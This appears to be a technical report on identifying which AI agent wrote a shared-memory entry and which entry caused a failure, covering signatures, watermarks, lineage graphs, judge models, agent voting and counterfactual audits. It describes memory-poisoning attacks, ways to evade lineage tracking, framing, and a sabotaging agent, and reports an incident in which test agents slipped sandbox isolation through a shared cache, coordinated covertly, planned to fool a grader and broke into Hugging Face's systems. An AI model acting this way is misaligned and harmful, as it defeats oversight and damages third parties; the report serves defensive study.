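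*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case. In 2030, a user lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection, and it starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude had approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that build, and some of the other agents no longer exist. The original Claude and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen.

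Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They want thick identification so that the law can penalise an AI system directly, since a penalty has no deterrent effect if it falls on a system with different goals from the one that acted. Neither kind necessarily identifies a single running instance.

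Asking the agents doesn't settle which one wrote an entry. According to *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), two copies can have identical memories and give the same answers about their identity, although only one has the authority to continue the original's work. The word "I" is also unclear. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines five things it could refer to: the model's weights, the running instance, the model family, a goal or a preference. If instance 2 reads the first entry and writes "I checked the projector earlier", that may be true if "I" means the venue agent's role but false if it means the instance.

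### Names, keys and signatures

The simplest evidence of authorship is a name field. If agents fill it in themselves, as on Salemi and colleagues' board, they can enter another agent's name, and checking entries against a list of permitted names catches only invented names. On an improvised message board, agents choose their own names.

The board's software can fill in the field instead, as PatchBoard's kernel does. If agents connect from other machines, the software needs a credential from each instance, such as a secret key it issued to that instance at the start. But an outsider who later doubts the record still has to trust the operator. A digital signature reduces this dependence because only the holder of a private key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

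RSA, an older signature scheme, illustrates the principle with small numbers:

1. The harness creates a private key, 7, and a public key, the pair 3 and 33. It enters the public key in a registry under the name of the instance.
2. The agent writes an entry, and the harness computes its hash. Suppose this is 4.
3. The harness raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
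4. Anyone who wants to check the entry raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

If somebody edits the entry and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Making a new signature would require the private key. Anyone could find the private key in this example, 7, by trial and error, but real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits.

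*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a defence for agent memory, signs every entry with the newer Ed25519 scheme. The user, the agent and any other permitted writer have separate keys. The signature covers the text, the writer's name, the time of writing and a hash of the prompt at that time, so nobody can change any of these unnoticed. The record's format is fixed down to the byte because a looser one might let an attacker construct two different entries that share a signature.

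A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the entry. How precisely this identifies the author depends on who has the key. If every instance has its own key, and the registry lists each instance's role, account and user, an auditor can look up all of these from a single signature. If the two venue instances share a key, the auditor can't tell from the signature which of them wrote that the projector works. If the organiser's whole account shares one key, the auditor can only narrow the author down to three instances.

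An attacker with a stolen key can write entries that pass every check. The operator can cancel the key, but then has to decide which entries to distrust, and may not know when the theft happened. A tamper-evident log helps by keeping a reliable record of the order in which entries arrived. Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers can't read private keys or alter the program that holds them. This is a large assumption when agents can run programs, because one agent might find another's key on the same machine.

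Even with safe keys, a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies with agents in a shared system each sign the record of what their own agents did, but notes that this proves only that the company committed to the record's accuracy, not that an action happened. It also recommends linking every agent to a responsible party that others can verify, because otherwise an investigation may end at an agent that belongs to none of the participants, like the unclaimed build of Claude.

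Arbel and colleagues propose a legal version of this link. AI systems would act through a new kind of company, owned by identifiable humans, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An investigator could use the certificate to find the owners but not to tell which of the company's AI systems had used it, so a blackboard would still need keys for individual instances.

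### A label for the person and the tool

Signatures require a key registry and a safe place for private keys. Many teams have neither but already use Git. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) presents a template for a project wiki that people and coding agents maintain together. Every entry in the wiki's log must begin with a line such as "by: A. Smith via claude-code". The person's name comes from Git's user setting, so the agent doesn't make one up.

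Each log entry also has to be a separate commit. Git's blame command lists, for every line of a file, the commit that last changed it, along with the commit's author and date. If one commit contained entries from two agents, the command would attribute both to the same author.

The label distinguishes A. Smith using Claude Code from A. Smith using Cursor, another coding tool, and from B. Jones using Claude Code. It has no session number, so it can't distinguish two Claude Code sessions that Smith runs side by side. The label and the commit take the person's name from the same setting, so if that setting is wrong, both show the same wrong name. An agent that can run Git commands can usually change the setting.

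Saboia Moreira and Sweet describe a design in which several kinds of agent use one wiki, but they do not yet report results for it. In the project where they planned to try it, only Claude Code was writing entries, and the Cursor integration was unfinished.

Their strongest evidence for detailed records comes from a project with two researchers, whose agents extracted answers from company websites. In two experiments, the agents appeared to have answered all 20 questions. One of the researchers rechecked the saved results and found that the software had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other had evidence behind them. After a repair, both experiments reached 18. The recheck was possible because the team had saved the details of every answer. The author label alone would have shown whose agent ran the experiments,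 but not that the scores were inflated.

### MemMark and choices between equally good entries

Names, signatures and commit records are separate from an entry's text, so a copy of the text alone doesn't include them, and anyone who controls the store can delete or replace them. Statistical marking instead puts evidence of which agent wrote the entry into choices the model already makes when it writes the entry.

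An ordinary text watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern a detector can recognise. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that such a mark identifies the model at best, not the account, because many customers use the same model. On the conference board, it would attribute all four entries to one author. A marking system needs separate keys to distinguish them.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) hides an owner's code in the way an agent's memory changes. When new information arrives, a memory system often has several acceptable choices about which old entry to update, which entry to link the new one to, or which of several equivalent wordings to use. The method asks the model for up to four options with a weight for each, and uses a secret key to choose among them.

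Suppose the model proposes three wordings:

- "The projector in Hall A is broken", with a weight of 50
- "Hall A's projector doesn't work", with a weight of 30
- "Hall A has no working projector", with a weight of 20

MemMark assigns the three wordings the positions 0 to 49, 50 to 79 and 80 to 99. Part of the owner's code gives a starting position, say 25. The key and the context of the decision give a shift that looks random to outsiders, say 38. The sum is 63, so MemMark stores the second wording. If a sum goes past 99, the count starts again from 0.

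A verifier with the key recalculates the shift of 38. Since the second wording covers positions 50 to 79, the starting position must have been between 12 and 41. Further decisions reveal more of the code. A wrong key gives a different shift and usually points to the wrong part of the range. Because the shifts look random, the first wording is still chosen about half the time, in line with its weight.

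The verifier also needs to know which options the model had, so MemMark stores them with the entry in a "sidecar". It adds hashes of the decisions, arranged in a Merkle tree with a signed root. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a 40-bit code they could recover with different amounts of surviving evidence:

| Regime | What survives | Share of the code recovered |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Full external log | 100% |
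| R2 | Part of the log | 8% with a tenth of it, 51% with half, 90% with nine tenths |
| R3 | Final memory snapshot, including sidecars | 100% |

A wrong key recovered 15 percent in the main snapshot test. The tampering tests imply that it recovered as much as 35 percent with some models, still far below 100.

To get the snapshot result, the verifier needs the sidecars as well as the entries, and anyone who controls the memory could delete the sidecars. Zhang and colleagues also compare MemMark with signed metadata. The signed version contained no hidden code, so recovering none from it doesn't show that signatures fail to identify a writer.

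They then tampered with the stored records in nine ways, each at three strengths. On A-MEM, one of the two memory systems they used, edits to the content reduced average recovery to 90 percent at the lowest strength and 47 percent at the highest. Deletions left recovery at 100 percent because the score covers only the surviving records, but the verifier detected that some were missing.

The tests used ten long conversations and three models. On average, answers based on marked memory scored 99.6 percent as high as answers based on unmarked memory. Scores rose by about 4 percent on A-MEM but fell by about 6 percent on the other system, Graphiti.

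For a shared blackboard, too little evidence is a bigger problem. A decision could in theory carry a little over one bit, but MemMark achieved 0.048 bits per decision in the default setting of one test. At that rate, a 40-bit code takes more than 800 decisions, and many agents write only a few entries. The experiments also used agents' long-term memories, not a board where several agents with different keys change one another's entries.

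### Implicit execution tracing and the choice of words

Sometimes even the store is unavailable and only the final text remains. For example, several agents may contribute to a report that someone pastes into an email without their names. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to identify who wrote each part from the words alone, using a method they call implicit execution tracing.

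A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one. In implicit execution tracing, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, depending on the preceding text. After "the projector is", the venue agent's key might raise the score of "faulty", while the scheduling agent's key might raise the score of "broken".

The auditor has a registry of all the keys. For each token, the auditor calculates how strongly each agent's key would have favoured it, then averages each agent's results over a sliding window of 64 tokens. The true author's average tends to be positive, while the others stay near zero. The auditor then looks for points where the pattern changes, divides the text there, and assigns each segment to the agent with the best score.

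Longer entries are easier to attribute, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an agent's key favours half the tokens, which count as +1, and the rest count as −1. Text by another agent averages about 0. If the key's own agent picks a favoured token 60 percent of the time, its text averages 0.2. Over 64 tokens, the chance variation in the average is about 0.125, so 0.2 isn't unusual for another agent's text. Over 400 tokens, the variation falls to 0.05, and an average of 0.2 is strong evidence that the key's agent wrote the entry. An entry like "Projector broken, repair on Friday" is much too short to attribute this way.

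Nian and colleagues tested groups of four, five and six agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, in three communication layouts with 484 samples each. These are the shares of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent when the agents worked in a chain:

| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit execution tracing | 86.3% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| KGW watermark, one key per agent | 81.6% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
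| Unigram watermark, one key per agent | 83.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% |
| Statistical model of each agent's style | 75.0% | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, from the text alone | 32.1% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Random guess | 25.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The star and tree layouts gave similar results, with accuracy between 81.8 and 86.7 percent across all nine combinations. GPT-5-mini did little better than chance. The two older watermarks came fairly close once each agent had its own key, so the separate keys probably account for much of the success.

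The method also recovers the order in which agents appear in the text. This order doesn't show who communicated with whom, since agents can work in parallel or exchange messages that never reach the final text. On a blackboard, the method wouldn't show which entries an agent had read.

Ordinary processing weakened the mark only moderately. In a test where the auditor already knew the segment boundaries, translating the text into another language and back reduced accuracy by 2.4 percent for French and 5.3 percent for Chinese. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced accuracy by 5.6 percent. Extra keys in the registry made almost no difference, even with twelve keys for four agents.

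In a separate test on records of failed tasks, Nian and colleagues tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure using three existing methods. The methods were right in 35 to 54 percent of cases when the records included the agents' names, but in at most 4 percent when the names were removed. Adding names recovered from the marks partly restored accuracy, to between 22 and 24 percent.

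The method assumes that agents cooperate, because each has to generate text with its key. This requires control over the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't give customers. Nian and colleagues don't claim that the method withstands deliberate removal or forgery of marks, and they acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the signal. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026), which covers watermarks in agents' behaviour, also describes reliable recovery in changing conditions as an open question.

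Another risk is that in both MemMark and implicit execution tracing, the secret key that detects a mark can also produce one, so a dishonest auditor could frame an agent. *AgentDID* (2026) describes publicly detectable watermarks, which avoid this problem. The writer embeds the mark with a private key, and anyone can detect it with public information, much as with a digital signature.

### Entries with several authors

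All these methods work best when one agent writes an entry and nobody rewrites it. But agents often merge entries. For example, the venue agent might write "Hall A looks free, but ask the venue before booking", and the catering agent might write "Lunch in Hall A from twelve to one". A tidying agent might then replace both with "Hall A is free except from twelve to one".

The name field, the signature and Git's blame command now all identify the tidying agent as the author. That is correct for the wording and for the omission of the advice to ask the venue. But the claim that the hall is free came from the venue agent, and if that claim is wrong, the tidying agent's only mistake may have been believing it.

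Marks in word choice would divide a longer summary differently between the agents. Passages that the tidying agent copied word for word would keep the original agent's mark, because the tokens are the same, while passages it paraphrased would carry its own mark, even if another agent supplied every fact in them.

Ouyang and Hou describe an attack that puts a harmful instruction on the board indirectly. The attacker places parts of the instruction in web pages or documents that an agent is likely to read. The agent combines them in a summary and signs it with its own key. The signature is genuine, so a later agent that checks it has no reason to suspect that an outsider influenced the entry.

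Ouyang and Hou tested signatures against three kinds of memory attack. Signatures stopped one but failed against the other two, including the attack through a summary. MemLineage, which also tracks where entries came from, stopped all three. The attacks followed a fixed script without a real language model, so the test shows how the defences work but not how often a model would be fooled.

MemLineage was also tested against six banking attacks on an agent that used a hosted model. With ordinary settings and no defence, one attack succeeded. When the agent was deliberately made vulnerable, all six succeeded, and signatures alone didn't prevent any of them. With MemLineage, none succeeded.

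In MemLineage, the signed record of a summary lists the entries that the summary came from. On the conference board, an auditor could follow this list from the merged entry back to the venue agent's original, which has its own signature and includes the advice to ask before booking. But a program has to estimate which entries in the model's context went into the summary, and signing the record doesn't make that estimate correct.

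## Which entry or agent caused an outcome

Suppose three agents use the conference board. Agent A posts that the projector in Hall A works, which is false. Agent B posts a summary of several entries that includes "Hall A is ready for talks with slides". Agent C reads the summary and books the opening talk in Hall A. The speaker then can't show her slides.

Authorship is easy to establish, since A wrote the error, B wrote the summary and C made the booking. Influence is harder to establish, because B had several entries in its context window and may have relied on last year's notes instead of A's entry. Responsibility also depends on what each agent should have done. If a technician had told A that the projector worked, A arguably would have done nothing wrong, even though its entry influenced the booking. If A had added that nobody had tested the projector and B had left this out of the summary,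 B would bear more of the blame. An agent whose job was to test the equipment may be responsible even if it wrote nothing.

### Lineage in MemLineage

MemLineage, the defence that signs every memory entry, also records lineage. Ouyang and Hou represent it as a directed graph, in which entries are points joined by arrows. When an agent writes a new entry, MemLineage adds an arrow to it from every entry then in the model's context. These older entries are the new entry's parents. Each arrow has a weight w from 0 to 1 that estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new entry.

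The graph's purpose is to pass on distrust. Every entry has a level from 0, for trusted, to 3, for text from an outside source such as a web page. A new entry c takes the highest level among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted. Agents can still read untrusted entries, but the software blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that depend on them.

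Suppose A copied its claim about the projector from an old web page, so its entry has level 3. The arrow from A's entry to B's summary has weight 0.8. The arrow from the summary to C's booking has weight 0.3, because C relied mainly on a trusted timetable.

| Entry | Weight of the arrow from the entry before | Level with a threshold of 0.4 | Level with a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's claim | – | 3 | 3 |
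| B's summary | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| C's booking | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the booking counts as trusted even though it depends on a claim from the web, while a threshold of 0.2 makes it untrusted. The rule compares each weight with the threshold separately and doesn't multiply weights along the chain, so with a threshold of 0.25 the booking would still get level 3, even though 0.8 × 0.3 is only 0.24.

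A low threshold can mark an outcome as untrusted because of a minor influence. If C had also briefly read a web page about lunch, and the arrow between them had a weight of 0.25, a threshold of 0.2 would mark the booking as untrusted for that reason alone.

The level describes where an entry came from, not whether it is true. If A had made its own mistake, its entry could have had level 0, and entries based on it would have inherited no distrust from it. An auditor could still follow the arrows back from the booking to A's entry.

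### Three ways to estimate the weights

Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust reaches the end of a chain if every weight along it exceeds the threshold. The proof is only as useful as the weights, and they describe three ways to get them:

| Method | How it sets the weight | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 1 for every entry that the agent retrieved or got from a tool | Almost none | Distrust survived chains of up to five steps at every tested threshold below 1 |
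| Judge model | A second language model scores each parent's influence | One call to a small model per write | With scripted scores that fell at each step, distrust survived five steps only at thresholds of 0.1 and below |
| Attention | Adds up the internal values that control how much the model draws on each part of its context | Requires a model whose internals the operator can read | None reported |

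The result for uniform weights follows from the rule, since 1 exceeds any threshold below 1. The drawback is that an entry counts as a full influence even if the model ignored it.

Ouyang and Hou used a fixed list of scores instead of a real model as the judge, so their test doesn't show how accurately a real judge would score influence. In the version where weights fell fastest, the first arrow had a weight of 0.9 and each later one had 70 percent of the weight before it, so the fifth had about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 worked for chains of three steps but not for chains of five. An operator who tested the threshold on a single summary would have set it too high for a board on which agents summarise each other's summaries.

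Signing and storing an entry takes 214 microseconds, and working out its level from eight parents takes one microsecond. A call to a judge model, which may have to read up to 20 candidate parents of 2,000 characters each, would take far longer.

In one test with live models, an agent summarised an outside document into its memory and read only the summary in a later session. With GPT-5.3-Codex and no defence, the agent made a forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, no such call got through.

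Ouyang and Hou also describe how an attacker could evade the graph. If the untrusted parent is missing from the record, the new entry looks trusted. The same happens if the attacker surrounds an untrusted text with so much trusted material that its weight falls below the threshold. An untrusted entry could even contain instructions that cause the judge to give it a low score. A stricter setting prevents the first attack by refusing sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had written directly.

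The graph can also miss a parent when there is no attacker. By definition, every entry in an agent's context is a parent, but the software automatically records only the results of the agent's latest retrieval. If C read A's entry an hour ago and has since searched for something else, the entry may still be in C's context, but the graph will omit it as a parent unless somebody declares it. Khan's measurements on S-Bus suggest that this could happen often, because agents used many entries that they had fetched in earlier steps.

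### Who&When and judges that read the whole record

Lineage shows the possible causes of a failure, but someone still has to decide which of them made the task fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this problem. It contains 184 records of failed tasks from two multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each record. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest critical error that causes the failure.

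In the original experiments, a language model acting as a judge either read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining record contained the mistake. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita*, an auditing system for groups of agents and robots, that the best results were 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the exact step.

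Du and Chen repeated the three procedures with a newer model, Qwen2.5-72B:

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| One step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Repeated halving | 41.8% | 33.7% |

Judges of this kind have therefore improved at finding the step but not the agent. *DeFA* (2026) reports similar accuracy for the step-by-step judge in three settings, at 41 to 47 percent for the agent and 22 to 27 percent for the step. About 60 percent of the judge's answers were within three steps of the correct one, which is close enough to help someone who plans to read that part of the record anyway. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, also reports a score that accepts near misses.

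Specialised methods may do better than these simple judges. AgenTracer, for example, trained a small model on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When accepts only one agent and one step as the correct answer for each record. In the projector case, if C had instructions to confirm the equipment before booking, A and C would both be reasonable answers, but a single-label benchmark would mark one of them wrong. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 percent of the Who&When records, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and wasn't the labelled culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several perspectives. Language models did well on it when they answered the same question several times, which suggests that their low scores on Who&When understate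 their ability.

### POIROT and the private vote

A single judge has to understand every agent's work and fit the whole record into one context window. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had the agents themselves look for the culprit instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists every component that could be at fault, including software, equipment and people.
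2. Each agent reviews its own part in the session and writes an assessment of itself and the others.
3. The agents read a summary of all the assessments and question each other.
4. Each agent votes in private for one component, several or none.
5. A program adds up the votes.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this with three models on 121 of the Who&When records and on two systems with planted faults. One was a simulated clinic for children learning to walk, and the other was a trading firm with twelve agents. They also tried versions that left out parts of the third step. These are the shares of correct answers for the trading firm, with 102 trials per model:

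| Model | Single judge | Vote after own assessment only | Vote after reading all assessments | Vote after reading and questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Sharing the assessments made the agents converge on the wrong culprit. One data feed in the trading sessions included financial results from after the simulated date. This was harmless, but most agents mentioned it. Agents that voted on their own usually still named the planted fault. After reading that others suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, which used this feed, agents often added it to their votes while keeping their original suspect. Nearly every agent then named the same innocent analyst, which got at least as many votes as the real culprit.

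After sharing, the agents also agreed more often on the other two test sets, though accuracy changed little there. The damage seems to require a conspicuous false lead. But real systems have plenty of harmless oddities that could become one, and a shared blackboard is an obvious place for agents to post their suspicions. An investigator who wants independent votes should keep the votes off the blackboard, much as Salemi and colleagues hid each helper's response from the others.

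Without the third step, the vote beat the single judge in all nine combinations of model and test set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Two details make the comparison less impressive. On the Who&When records, DeepSeek scored 55.4 percent with the vote and 30.6 percent with the single judge, but the single judge's score was below the roughly 36 percent expected from picking an agent at random. The program that counted the votes also returned exactly as many culprits as there really were, a number an investigator wouldn't know. The paper's main text mentions no such help for the single judge.

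Independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the judge on the clinic and the trading firm. The full procedure used up to 111 times as many.

Voting also relies on the agents' honesty and judgement, so it isn't a good way to catch deliberate sabotage. One planted fault was an agent that was supposed to argue for an investment but systematically undermined the case while appearing to do its job. The full procedure identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs.

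### Removing an entry and running the task again

A counterfactual test checks by experiment whether the outcome would have changed without a particular entry, whereas judges and votes give opinions about what happened. The investigator restores the board to an earlier state, removes the entry and reruns the agents from there.

In the projector case, if removing A's entry leaves B with no basis for its summary and C books Hall B instead, A's entry was a cause of the original booking. The investigator can test B's summary the same way. If C still books Hall A because it finds A's original entry on the board, the booking didn't depend on the summary.

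The test fails if two agents post the same error independently. Suppose agent D also posts that the projector works, C reads both entries, and either one would be enough to convince it:

| What the investigator removes | What C reads about the projector | Where C books the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A's and D's entries | Hall A |
| A's entry | D's entry | Hall A |
| D's entry | A's entry | Hall A |
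| Both entries | Nothing | Hall B |

C wouldn't have made the mistake if both entries had been missing, but either one alone was enough to cause it. The simple test of removing one entry at a time therefore wrongly implies that neither was a cause.

Du and Chen solve this with a definition of cause that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. It tests sets of entries instead of only single ones. A set X is a cause if removing all of it changes the outcome and no smaller part of it would do. Each member then gets a grade:

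ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of entries in the set, and |W| is the number of other facts the investigator must hold fixed at their recorded values for the test to work. In the example, X contains A's and D's entries and W is empty, so each entry gets ½. With three independent copies of the error, each would get ⅓.

These grades don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't shares of the blame. If A's entry is the only copy and C reads only B's summary, removing either A's entry or the summary prevents the mistake, so both get a grade of 1.

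The grades also depend on how C makes decisions. Suppose C books a hall only when two agents confirm that the projector works. Removing either entry would then prevent the booking, so each would get a grade of 1 instead of ½. The board and the booking look the same in both versions, so an investigator can't distinguish them without rerunning C or knowing its rules.

Rerunning a language model is difficult because its behavior may change for irrelevant reasons. Du and Chen get exact repeats by fixing the model's weights and random seeds and running one replay at a time. Processing several requests together can change the model's rounding enough to alter the result.

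Customers of commercial models usually can't control these things, so they have to compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the entry. With 100 reruns of each version and a 5 percent risk of error, Du and Chen's formula requires the bad outcome to be rarer without the entry by about 30 percentage points plus whatever minimum effect the investigator has set. An entry that raised the risk of a bad booking from 10 to 30 percent would therefore go unreported.

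### Audita and its certificates

Audita combines the counterfactual test with a signed, tamper-evident log. Each message has to cite the messages it acts on and specify the effect it is meant to have, and recipients acknowledge delivery. After an incident, the operator defines the harm as a condition, such as "a talk with slides is in a hall without a working projector". The program then does the following:

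1. It follows the citations back from the harm to find the messages that may have contributed.
2. It discards messages whose intended effect never happened or never reached the harm.
3. It looks for the smallest sets of causes and grades them. A required message that nobody sent can also be a cause.
4. It reruns the incident without each proposed cause and reports only those whose removal reduces the risk by a set amount.
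5. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

In the last step, the program labels an agent culpable only if the agent broke a duty and contributed to the harm. If A followed every rule and still got the projector wrong, it counts as involved but not culpable.

The finding of culpability then depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8 percent of cases.

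Du and Chen prove several guarantees about the results:

- If the replay is exact, every reported cause really made a difference.
- The program never finds an agent culpable if the agent followed its registered duties.
- Deleting records can make a guilty agent's role uncertain, but it can't produce a finding of innocence. The program reports what is missing and who wrote it.
- If agents arrange for an innocent agent's message to cause harm, the program issues a certificate that names them and grades their part in it.

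The certificate in the last guarantee deals with a form of framing. Suppose C wants to sabotage the conference and blame A. It adopts the rule "if A has posted anything about Hall A, book the talk there and cite A; otherwise book Hall B". A's entry is then a cause of the bad booking, which wouldn't have happened without it. Signatures and hashes don't help, because nobody has forged anything. To issue the certificate, the program replaces C's behaviour with what C's duties require and shows that A's entry then no longer decides the outcome. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, the victim's message counted as a cause every time, but the program never found the victim culpable.

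If agents sometimes make honest mistakes, any audit of the record that never blames an agent that followed the rules will miss some wrong answers that led to harm. To catch them all, the auditor would need to know the right answer to the original task, in this case whether the projector works.

The guarantees assume that the operator can rerun the system exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. The second assumption is the hardest to meet for agents with web access or shared files. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31 percent of the coordination off the channel, the audit failed to assign an average of 0.157 of the responsibility it should have assigned, though it didn't shift any of that responsibility to another agent.

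In experiments with agents that solved maths problems together, Du and Chen measured how far each method's grades were from the true ones. The average error was 0.589 for a single judge and 0.159 for the version of Audita that works without knowing the correct answers. They defined the true grades with the same ideas of cause and duty that Audita uses, so the comparison partly measures agreement with their own definition.

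A separate test on accidents without a culprit is more convincing. Audita named no culprit in any of 300 cases, while language-model judges named one in every run, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". On Who&When, whose records cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases. This roughly matched the judges that read the whole record at once or repeatedly halved it, but was ten percentage points below the judge that read it one step at a time.

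The search for sets of causes also gets slow as the number of possible causes grows. It took 0.9 seconds with 8 and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added cause. At that rate, 20 would take over an hour, and a busy board could easily hold 20 entries that might have affected the outcome.

### Which methods need read logs

The methods differ in what they require about who received which entries:

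| Method | What it needs about reads |
|---|---|
| MemLineage | A record of what each agent retrieved before it wrote |
| Judge model | No separate read log, if the record of the run includes the entries that each agent received |
| POIROT | No separate read log, if each agent's transcript includes the entries it received |
| Removing an entry and rerunning | The board's earlier state is enough for a simple test, but duplicates and searches require a read log |
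| Audita | Citations and delivery receipts, which together serve as a read log |

A delivery receipt shows that a message reached an agent, while a citation is only the agent's own report that it acted on the message.

The two copies of the projector error show why the simple test isn't always enough. Suppose C had searched the board by content and received only the top result, A's entry, while D's copy ranked second. If the investigator removes A's entry and reruns the search, D's copy moves to first place, C reads it, and the talk goes into Hall A again. Without a read log, A's entry seems to have made no difference, and testing both entries together would give A and D half a grade each.

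With a read log, the investigator can see that C never received D's copy and leave that copy out of the rerun. Removing A's entry then changes the booking, so A's entry gets a grade of 1 and D's gets 0. If D had a duty to check the projector before posting, Audita would still report that D breached that duty, but separately from the cause of the booking.

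## Two cases in which agents made their own message boards

A blackboard has a read log only if its designers add one. In 2026, two groups of OpenAI agents communicated through stores that nobody had designed for communication: a software server's cache and a nearly abandoned German wiki. Investigators had to rely on whatever records the two stores and the agents had left. They could read the reasoning of the agents that used the cache, but only on OpenAI's premises and under its conditions. The wiki evidence was open to anyone and consisted of the agents' posts and some network addresses.

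### Messages in directory names

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But the sandboxes all installed software through one shared server, which ran a package repository called Artifactory.

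According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. They searched their environment for another way to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents on the server. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

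Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that one agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had discovered that it could create directories in the server's cache and that other agents could see their names. Late on 8 July, it created this one:

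zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

The name contains the whole message: the task, the bug number, a note that no other part of the program uses the bug's output ("no consumer"), and a request for ideas. The agents' usual tool listed the cache in reverse alphabetical order, so names that began with "zz" came first.

Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. To send a file, an agent split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and used each piece as a name.

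The agents gradually added features that a designer might have built into a blackboard. Some set up mailboxes because the main list had become too long. Others posted HOLD or VETO to stop peers from changing something shared. A second agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes. It had the same task and a larger budget, and it became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

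On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues found 19 public keys and 429 signed messages. Nobody had registered the keys beforehand, so a signature showed only that a message came from the same source as earlier messages signed with that key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

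Within hours, the agents had worked out how to derive the flags. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a model would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool that model. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

Instead they looked for information about the scoring, which led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on 11 July. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in, and about 700 took part in total. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

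### How the investigators reconstructed the board

The investigators had a copy of the board and a set of transcripts. OpenAI had copied the relevant part of the cache on 20 July, with about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had names that began with "zz". Wijk and colleagues sorted these by their wording:

| Type of entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files (5,855 files in all) | 1,048,169 |
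| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as HOLD and VETO | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised, probably mostly pieces of files | 81,751 |

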